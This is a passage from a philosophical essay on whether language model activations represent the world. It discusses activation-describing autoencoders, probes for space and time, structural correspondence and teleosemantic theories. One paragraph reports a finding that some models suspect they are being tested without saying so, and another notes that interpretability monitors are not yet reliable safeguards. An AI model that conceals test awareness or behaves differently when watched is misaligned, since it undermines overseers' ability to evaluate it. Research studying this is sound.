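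Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the end of the given line, before the model had written anything. The "rabbit" feature most naturally represents the word, since rhyme depends on sound. It is less clear whether the "Texas" feature represents the state or its name, because the swap to "Sacramento" fits both.

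### Translating activations into sentences

Other tools describe activations in ordinary English. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about activations, which requires training examples with answers that researchers can already supply. Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, don't need such answers. One copy of the model receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a reconstruction ĥ close to the original, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

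FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to repeat the rhyming experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version and steered the model along the difference between the two. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

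Researchers can't easily tell whether a description of an activation is true. Anthropic explains that they don't know what the activation encodes, so they judge the description by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. They apply this objection to Anthropic's finding that some models suspect they are being tested but don't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often during tests than during ordinary use, and less often once researchers had made the tests more realistic. But a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern.

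Some experimental evidence supports this objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained the tools on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them throughout training. Every score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions revealed less about when a book was written and how the model had solved maths problems, although the reconstructions kept improving.

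The tools reveal real information. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to identify an essay writer's native language or a book's period, it was usually more accurate with descriptions of its activations than with the text. The descriptions also contain many false details, often close to the truth. For example, when a text is about a dynasty, the description may name a king the text never mentions. Short extra training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones greatly improved accuracy, but only for claims that someone can check against the text, and claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check.

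The tools did less well on a question closer to the use condition. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a mark beside a wrong option. When Qwen answered wrongly, they asked whether the mark was responsible, meaning that removing it would change the answer. The descriptions became no better at revealing this after the first 100 steps, and none of the improvements to the method helped. In another 2026 study, Karvonen and colleagues found that several tools for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For now, these tools are better at suggesting what information a state carries than at showing what the model does with it.

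Two interpretability teams have changed their priorities accordingly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said in December that Anthropic's team was moving away from its original aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts, which had proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

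### What a convincing test of use would include

To show that a model uses information about a property, such as which city is a country's capital, a researcher would need:

- inputs for which the property and its closest rival predict different outputs, with the predictions made before the edit
- a measurement of how far the edited activations lie from those the model produces naturally
- evidence from unedited runs that the edited direction varies with the property and that later layers respond to it
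- success on names and texts that played no part in finding the edit, and failure of the same procedure on a model with random weights
- for any deletion that seems to have no effect, a repeat with the later components held at their normal values

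## Internal structure that mirrors structure in the world

An experiment could pass all of these tests without explaining why an activation is about Warsaw rather than something else that varies with it. According to structural theories, part of the answer may lie in how activations relate to one another. A road map represents a region partly because its marks are arranged like the towns, and states in a brain or a language model may represent things in the same way.

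### Relations that match

Philosophers call a match of this kind a structural correspondence. It consists of a map f that assigns something in the world to each internal state, so that a relation R among the states goes with a relation S among the things:

a R b if and only if f(a) S f(b)

Berlin, Warsaw and Minsk lie in that order from west to east. Suppose a model computes one activation for each name, and a researcher finds a direction along which the activations have readings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Let f assign each activation to the city whose name produced it, let R be "has a lower reading than", and let S be "lies west of". The formula then holds for every pair, so the readings preserve the cities' order. They don't preserve the spacing, because Warsaw is closer to Minsk than to Berlin, but its reading is closer to Berlin's. A claim of structural correspondence therefore has to specify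 which relation the map preserves.

R and S can be different kinds of relation. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so the strength of a connection corresponds to nearness in space. According to several models of navigation, the brain can find the shortest route to a goal by running this network while the rat is not moving.

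Chris Swoyer, Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, and Nicholas Shea have defended structural accounts. Some structuralists hold that representation always depends on structural correspondence, while others treat correspondence as one basis among several. Hardly any think it is enough by itself.

A structural account of representation allows for error, unlike an informational one. If the reading for Minsk were 0.4, the activations would put Minsk between Berlin and Warsaw, and one of the three pairs would be in the wrong order. But this is an error only if something already links that activation to Minsk. If we could instead assign the activation with the reading of 0.4 to Warsaw and the one with 0.5 to Minsk, the match would be perfect again. In experiments on language models, researchers determine which activation stands for which city by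 giving the model each name and recording the resulting activation, so a structural account of these results also relies on an informational or causal link.

### Newman's objection

Specifying which internal states correspond to which things in the world still leaves open which relation among those things the internal structure mirrors. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection of things has any structure you like, provided there are enough of them.

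Any three distinct states a, b and c can match the west-to-east order of the three cities exactly. The states could be an untrained network's activations for the cities' names. We can define R as the relation that holds from a to b, from a to c and from b to c, and in no other case. Then a bears R to b just as Berlin lies west of Warsaw, and the other pairs correspond in the same way. This construction requires only that the states be distinct.

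Researchers can still find arbitrary matches if they reject R as an artificial list of pairs and count only real relations among activations, such as order along a direction. Suppose each activation contains two numbers, with a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1). The direction (1, 2) gives readings of 0, 1 and 2, so the order is a, b, c. The direction (2, 1) gives the order a, c, b, and (−1, 1) gives b, a, c. Other directions produce the remaining three orders. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so a researcher with only a few dozen cities could find a direction that arranged them in any order.

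Experiments can reduce this freedom by using many more items than there are numbers in an activation and by testing the direction on items not used to find it. Success then shows that the match is not a coincidence, but not that the model uses it, because a trained network has many regular relations among its states and most of them may play no part in what it does.

### Exploited correspondences

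The usual remedy is to require that the system exploit the correspondence. Williams, drawing on Shea's work, divides this requirement into two.

**Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the internal relation. In Shea's example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and they can be paired with things around a person so that their shades preserve a relation among those things. The shades still don't represent that relation, because no process in the brain responds to differences in colour. In a language model, the output has to depend on how activations are related, for example on which of two activation values is higher. Showing that an edit to one activation changes the output is not enough.

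**Success relevance.** The system's success at a task must depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might respond to those internal distances. But the frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids moved, so the match does not explain its success.

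Success relevance requires a standard of success, which for a language model might be predicting the next token or giving a true answer. Which standard applies depends on how training fixes the model's task, but much of the evidence can be assessed before deciding this.

### Colours and directions

Colours are a convenient test because their structure is well studied and a model trained only on text receives no visual input. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the vectors for 18 colour words in models such as BERT with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. One of their methods, representational similarity analysis, measures the correlation, across pairs of colours, between how similar the two words' vectors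 are and how similar the two colours look. This method needs no map between the two spaces.

The correspondence was modest but statistically significant. With the other method, which fitted a linear map from activations to colours, simple models built from counts of how often words occur together scored nearly as well as the language models. The match with colour space may therefore be a by-product of how people use colour words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that writers probably mention red and orange together more often than red and green. More recent studies have found a clearer pattern. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models arrange the hues of the colour wheel in a circle.

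Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could use such structure. They gave GPT models 60 examples that each paired a colour's RGB code (its amounts of red, green and blue) with its name, such as "[255, 165, 0]" with "orange". All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the models had to name colours from another part. The models might have memorised the standard codes, so Patel and Pavlick also used a rotated version in which every code was paired with a different name but the relations among the colours stayed the same.

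Yetman reports that the right name was among the model's top three answers 36% of the time in both versions. A model looking up memorised codes should have done much worse on the rotated version. Yetman infers that the model had learned the structure of colour space and used it to work out where the new colours belonged. This is a reasonable explanation of the equal scores, though the model was still wrong about most colours.

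Patel and Pavlick tested directions with small grids of text characters, in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". After seeing examples of only some directions, GPT-3 could name others, even when the whole grid world was rotated, but the smaller models could not. Patel and Pavlick conclude that models trained only on text may learn enough conceptual structure that a few examples can connect it to a new domain.

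Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies of colour and direction as evidence that language models meet the structure condition. The studies establish a correspondence, and the rotated tests suggest that it contributes to the models' success. But Patel and Pavlick examined only the models' answers, so their results don't identify which internal relation produced those answers.

The skill may also be fragile. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, a 2026 test of spatial reasoning in eight languages, includes a rotation task that GPT-4o passed 1.9% of the time in English, 26.9% in Korean and never in Spanish. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed it 31.1% of the time in Arabic and never in English. Such large differences would be surprising if a model used the same spatial structure in every language, though a model can also fail the test because it misreads the instructions. The models tested were not the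 strongest of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

### Maps and timelines

In the largest study of structure, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's pretrained Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and news events. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from it. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model. R² is the share of the variation in positions or dates that the probe accounts for on new names, and 1 means perfect prediction.

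| Names | Number | R² | Error on an ordinary test | Error when the probe's training left out the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
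| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

The activations contain 8,192 numbers, so a probe could not have fitted an arbitrary arrangement of 39,585 places, and it had to predict the positions of places it had not been trained on. Non-linear probes did hardly better than linear ones. Newman's objection therefore has little force here, but Gurnee and Tegmark raise a more specific worry, that the model might only record which country each place is in. A probe could then learn each country's average latitude and longitude and place all its cities there. The map would look good even though its geometry came from the probe.

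The last two columns of the table show a test of this. For Warsaw, for example, the error is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to Warsaw's true position than Warsaw's own predicted position is. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out every place in a country, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned a map, and note that it could instead have a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

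The evidence for a timeline is stronger. Leaving a century of historical figures out of the probe's training data barely changed the error. A probe that had only learned the average date for each century would have had no average for the missing one.

To find out whether the model uses the map or the timeline, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights lined up with the probes' directions. One neuron in Llama-2-7b was correlated with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at various values. This changed the decade the model predicted for the song, film and book they tested. So the output is sensitive to position along something like a time axis, at least in these three cases.

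For places, Williams describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues on DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Shifting a city's activation away from the position that a probe associated with its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and shifting it towards that position helped slightly. This is close to a test of success relevance, because it changes how well the internal structure matches the world and measures the effect on performance. But a model doesn't need a map to name a city's country, and the result would be the same if moving the activation also disturbed the information about which country the city was in. Asking which of two cities lies farther north would be a better test.

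More recent evidence connects the time axis to performance on harder tasks. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' accuracy on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events with how close their internal arrangement of dates is to a straight line. In languages with plenty of training text, models with straighter arrangements were more accurate, and the arrangement of years was usually a better predictor than that of months or days. We would expect this correlation if models used the axis, but also if better models simply had both straighter axes and better reasoning. Showing that models use the axis therefore requires an intervention.

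### Beliefs about a hidden process

With real text, nobody can say exactly what structure a perfect predictor should have. With artificial text, researchers can calculate it. Suppose a program endlessly prints 0, then 1, then a random digit. At each moment it is in one of three hidden states, depending on whether it is about to print the 0, the 1 or the random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point can only assign a probability to each state. The list of these probabilities, η, is the reader's belief state, and after each new digit x it changes by Bayes' rule:

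η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

T(x) is a table of the probabilities that the program prints x and moves from one state to another.

After "01", the reader knows that the random digit is next. After "10", the program is equally likely to print the 0 or the 1 next. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a system that only had to predict that digit could treat the two cases alike. But the cases differ in the digit after that, which must be 0 if the reader has seen "01" and can be either if the reader has seen "10".

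In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on processes of this kind. For one process, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Using 20% of the inputs, they fitted a linear map from the model's 64-number activations to the belief states. The fractal appeared when they applied the map to the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal came from the model and not from the fitting.

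A second process generates two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit, so beliefs can be distinguished from next-token predictions. Distances between the model's activations matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This structure was spread over several layers but missing from the last one, where only the next token still matters.

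These results refute the idea that a model trained to predict the next token can mirror only next-token probabilities. They don't show whether the model represents the hidden process or only the text it produces, because a belief state amounts to a prediction of the whole future sequence of digits. A sceptic can describe the fractal as a map of possible continuations, just as Othello-GPT's board representation can be described as a summary of legal moves. Shai and colleagues also read the geometry from activations without editing them, so they show that it corresponds to belief states but not that the model uses it.

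### From countries to capitals

The best evidence of causal sensitivity to a relation comes from the experiment behind the Warsaw example. In word embeddings from 2013, subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen". The four words form a parallelogram, and a similar one would link countries with their capitals:

h(Warsaw) − h(Poland) ≈ h(Beijing) − h(China)

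Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a mechanism of this kind in GPT2-Medium. They asked the model for the capital of Poland and converted the activation at each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. At layer 18 the top prediction was "Poland". In layer 19 the small neural network added a list of numbers to the activation, and the top prediction became "Warsaw".

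They then added the same list while the model was processing "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", a meaningless text that has nothing to do with capitals. The model would ordinarily continue with "China", but with the list added, its top prediction became "Beijing". So the list moves an activation from a country to its capital rather than encoding Warsaw in particular. This is possible only if the model's activations for a country and its capital are related in a similar way across different countries.

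The method was much less reliable across the full set of 248 countries and territories. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth place among the model's predictions to third. It became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases, and in about 37% the addition had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little about some less frequently mentioned countries. Some errors were stranger, such as Vienna for the capital of Armenia. The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense.

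*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) offers a further reason why such arithmetic often fails. A model's activation for "boat" carries much more than the word's meaning, and may also record that the word begins with "b", is a singular noun and rhymes with "coat". The arithmetic works only within the part of the activation that concerns meaning, while a different part supports similar arithmetic on spelling. One activation can therefore belong to several structures, so anyone who claims that it mirrors the world has to specify which part of it the later layers respond to.

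Williams treats the capital-city experiment as evidence that some relations between activations affect what a model does, unlike the shades of Shea's neurons. That seems right where the addition worked. Success relevance is harder to establish, because "Warsaw" is both the correct answer and the likely next word.

### Word statistics that mirror the world

If a map from activations to words preserves a relation, and a map from words to things preserves it too, then the combined map from activations to things also preserves it. A model that mirrored only patterns in text would therefore also mirror the world, to the extent that the text did. Williams argues that in such a case the match with the world could be a side effect, and only the match between activations and word statistics would be explanatory.

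Karkada and colleagues provide the most detailed support for this alternative. They studied simple word embeddings, which a program computes only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies, the relevant quantity is approximately

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

The co-occurrence measure is zero for word pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts and positive for pairs that occur together more often. The embeddings capture the strongest patterns in the table of these values.

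For the months, Karkada and colleagues found that M depends almost entirely on how far apart two months are in the calendar. "March" goes with "April" about as strongly as "August" does with "September". Each row of the 12-by-12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and a standard theorem says that the patterns in such a table are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year, so the two main coordinates of month m are proportional to

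(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

The twelve months lie at evenly spaced points on a circle. Years in history don't wrap around, so by the same reasoning they should lie on an open curve with ripples. For American states, the strongest waves vary slowly across the country, which is why a linear probe can recover a map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, a 2026 paper, extends this kind of explanation to hierarchies of concepts, which Karkada and colleagues did not explain.

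So a circle of months or a rough map of the United States is no evidence that a model has gone beyond counting words. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that these shapes have nothing to do with seasons or geography. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia data, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) The circle survived because "ski" occurs with "December" more than with "August", "beach" shows the opposite pattern, and a great many other words vary with the time of year. In their model of this effect, the season itself is a hidden variable t that raises or lowers the probability of each word i:

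P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the word's peak season, and g is highest then and falls on either side. The statistics have the structure of a year because the year affected what people wrote, so their match with the seasons is not a coincidence. But they reflect the seasons as writers describe them. English texts link December with skiing, although December is summer in Sydney.

Large language models also do more than store fixed embeddings. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer, so the model is using context to position the word. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, earlier attempts to recover maps from word embeddings covered only a few hundred well-known cities and produced fairly weak correlations. The better maps in Llama-2 may depend on text that describes locations outright, such as a sentence saying that one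 town is north of another. That information still comes from text, but it describes where places are, not just which names occur together.

Karkada and colleagues argue that the shapes matter because models use them, for example to do arithmetic with months. This claim needs testing for each shape, because a model could have the right structure but do the calculation another way. They cite *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026), which reports in its subtitle that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If Llama works out five months after November by adding 5 to 11 and converting the result, it may not be using the twelve-month circle to add.

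Williams proposes an experiment to determine which correspondence a model exploits. A researcher would adjust the activations at one layer to match the real structure more closely, then to match the word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on performance. This requires cases where the real structure and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". If the model relies on an internal step that tracks real capitals, moving the activations towards the real relation should improve its performance more. Chen and colleagues manipulated only the match with real coordinates, so their experiment can't show which correspondence the model exploits.

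### Do all models converge on one structure?

Comparing models trained on different kinds of data is another way to examine whether their internal structure reflects more than word statistics. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as models improve, their activations converge on one structure, whatever their design and whether they process text or images, because all the data come from the same reality. If this is right, the internal structure of a model trained only on text increasingly matches the world, and not just the text, as the model improves.

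To test for convergence, researchers give a language model a set of captions and an image model the matching pictures, then compare how the items relate to one another in each model's activations. One measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would on average share about 1% of these neighbours by chance (10 out of 1,023). Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarities across all pairs of items.

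Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on such measures by chance. With a fixed number of items, CKA between unrelated activations rises as the number of activation dimensions grows. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match well by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

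Their correction is to shuffle which picture goes with which caption, repeat the whole comparison many times, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds a threshold, τ, that 95% of the shuffled scores do not pass:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

The correction turns a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 into about 0.07. Across 204 pairs of language and image models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

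For a structural theory, the difference between preserving which items are neighbours and preserving how far apart they are matters. A metro map shows which stations are next to each other but distorts the distances between them, so it is useful for changing trains but unreliable for walking. Similarly, if an internal structure matches the world only in which items are neighbours, that match would support content about which things are alike, but not about how much they differ.

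The dispute over distances is unresolved. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers, so convergence on overall structure remains an open question. But the case for that convergence was already weak, since Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, as quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is not simply between local and global structure.

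Even if convergence is real, it may have a different cause. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and act on. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that brains and artificial networks share structure where they face the same constraints, including their data, senses and goals. A text model and an image model might then share structure because people wrote the text and took the pictures.

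If every good system approaches one best structure, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, the remaining differences between systems should be random errors. On the Umwelt view, many of them should be systematic and useful. Bosch and colleagues cite image models that recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape, and mantis shrimps, which have sixteen types of light receptor while people have three. These cases are evidence against a strong version of the Platonic hypothesis, but weaker evidence against the claim that systems with enough data and capacity would converge, since no existing system is near that limit. Bosch and colleagues expect differences to persist even at that limit.

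Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained systems share a good deal of structure, but reject the Platonic interpretation. They describe a study by Du and colleagues in which people, ChatGPT-3.5 and a model that also processes images picked the odd one out from sets of objects. Across 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects, the models' similarity structure was strongly aligned with people's. This is evidence that the models share a structure with people, which might reflect the world, human brains or conditions on Earth. Landau and Keren make the more basic objection that alignment measures don't establish what a model's activations are about, even when two models have identical relations among their activations.

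Agreement between text and image models is still hard to explain by word statistics alone. Two of the five families of image models that Gröger and colleagues tested, MAE and DINOv2, learned from pictures without captions, so they had no access to patterns of word use. Any neighbourhoods they share with a text model must come from outside language, either from the things themselves or from what people choose to photograph and write about. This match can exist even if neither model uses it.

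## Selection history: whether training gives internal states a function

The selection condition requires that evolution, learning or training retained a state because the state carried information about what it represents. Unlike the earlier conditions, it distinguishes activations that match the world for a reason from activations that match it by luck. Philosophers who defend this condition mainly want it to explain how a state can be wrong.

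### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. The selected-effects theory, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe as the dominant view of biological function, explains this difference by selection history. Animals still have hearts because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, while the sound played no part in this.

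A heart in cardiac arrest can't pump, but pumping is still its function, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did rather than on its present condition. The main rival theory, proposed by Robert Cummins in 1975, holds that a part's function is its contribution to what the whole system does. A stopped heart makes no contribution, which makes it hard to say what it is failing to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), some of Cummins's supporters reply that biology doesn't need the idea of malfunction, and others that malfunctioning just means working in a statistically unusual way.

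A trait can also lose its function. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings that natural selection favoured for flight, but flippers are not for flying. Some versions of the theory therefore consider only recent selection when determining a trait's function.

Teleosemantics applies this idea to internal states. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of responding to edges, because responding to edges helped the animal's ancestors. In Kanizsa's triangle, three notched discs make people see the sides of a triangle that nobody has drawn. The cells respond although no edge is there, so they fail to perform their function, and on a teleosemantic theory they misrepresent. Something can therefore cause a state without being part of its content, as the discs do here.

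### Four accounts of the frog

Teleosemantic theories disagree about which part of a state's history fixes its content. The standard test case is a frog whose visual system sends a signal when something small, dark and moving crosses its view. The signal makes the frog shoot out its tongue. If someone throws a lead pellet past the frog, the same thing happens.

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the signal's consumer, meaning whatever uses the signal. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that fires the tongue. Evolution favoured this mechanism because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means that frog food is there, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. This also deals with the problem of distance, since neither light nor an image on the retina feeds a frog. The signal does not have to be reliable. Beavers slap the water with their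 tails to warn other beavers, and a slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that diving for cover saved enough beavers when the danger was real.

Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this benefit. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no predators here", but it seems more natural to say that the kimu see red.

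Karen Neander's theory gives the more natural answer about the kimu because it bases content on what the visual system responds to. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier summarises it as the view that a perceptual state represents F if and only if its function is to be caused by F. Evolution favoured frogs whose cells responded to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the signal represents. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so the signal is correct, though the frog is unlucky. The same is true when a frog snaps at a bee. The theory still allows for error, for instance when damaged cells fire with nothing there.

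Collier contrasts this with a version in which the state's function is to vary with F, whether or not F causes it. Only the second version would let a state represent the eclipse of 2045, which can't have caused anything yet.

Fred Dretske added function to the informational theory in the 1980s, but worried that a state's function could be ambiguous. His example was a kind of marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads down to mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen that kills them. In that case the magnets have misrepresented if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but have worked correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured them for both, since they indicate low oxygen by indicating the field's direction.

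Dretske answered in 1986 that definite content requires learning. If an animal can always learn new signs of the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearby causes that its state could represent instead. Critics doubt this argument. Requiring learning would also mean that innate senses have no definite content, and Dretske seems to have dropped the general requirement two years later.

In Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, an outcome can become a system's function through natural selection, because it helps the system persist, or because feedback reinforces it. A state's content is then whatever the state has to match if we are to explain how the system succeeds in producing that outcome. Landau and Keren see this as a way to extend teleosemantics to artificial systems.

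| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's signal means | Is the signal wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the tongue mechanism needed in order to feed frogs | Frog food is there | Yes |
| Neander | What evolution favoured the visual cells for responding to | Something small, dark and moving is there | No |
| Dretske (1986) | What the animal learned to use the state to indicate | Nothing definite, if the response is innate | No clear answer |
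| Shea | The match that explains the frog's success in feeding | Probably that food is there | Yes |

Philosophers have tried for decades to settle what the frog's internal state represents, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the proposals is convincing. The same disagreement would arise for a language model, because its earliest layers respond only to tokens even if its success depends on something further away. All four theories require a history of selection or learning, so they apply to a model only if training provides one.

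### What one update does

Suppose a model has to choose between "Warsaw" and "Lima" after the words "The capital is". It has a feature x that is 1 if the earlier text was about Poland and −1 if it was about Peru. A weight w determines how strongly this feature affects the output:

P("Warsaw") = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

Before training, w is 0, so the probability is 0.5 in both cases. Let y be 1 if the next word is actually "Warsaw" and 0 if it is "Lima". Gradient descent with step size η then changes the weight by

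Δw = η(y − P)x

With a step size of 1, a text about Poland gives an update of (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and a text about Peru gives (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5, so the average update is 0.5. Once w is 0.5, the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of about 0.62 after a text about Poland. The next update adds only 0.38 because the error is smaller.

Suppose instead that the feature is 1 if the text has an even number of words and −1 if it has an odd number. "Warsaw" is the next word in half of the even texts and half of the odd ones. Half of the updates are 0.5 and half are −0.5, so they average zero, and the weight changes only through random fluctuation.

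So the weight rises only because the feature carries information about the country. As with hearts, an effect explains why the thing that produces it is there.

The weights that compute the feature also change. If v is a weight in an earlier layer, its update is

Δv = η(y − P)w × ∂x/∂v

where ∂x/∂v is how much the feature changes with v. While w is 0, this update is zero too, so training does nothing to improve a feature that the output ignores. Once w is 0.5, training starts to adjust v in ways that make the feature more useful. (In real models, the weights start at small random values, so both kinds of change begin together.) The part that computes the feature and the part that uses it therefore adapt to each other, much as Millikan requires of producers and consumers.

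Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that theories like these can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything, because they assume a system already organised to use its states. The example does assume some organisation, namely a path from the feature to the output and a program that compares the output with the real next word. But neither has to represent Poland for the weight to change, so the account isn't circular in that respect.

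Wu also requires the system's own organisation, rather than an outside observer, to detect a failure. This is stricter than the selected-effects theory, under which a heart can malfunction without anything in the body detecting it. A model in use contains nothing that checks its answers against the next word.

### Directed change and a single network

Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as artificial selection, because weights that reduce error are more likely to last. Unlike random mutation, gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes have a clear goal, and normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

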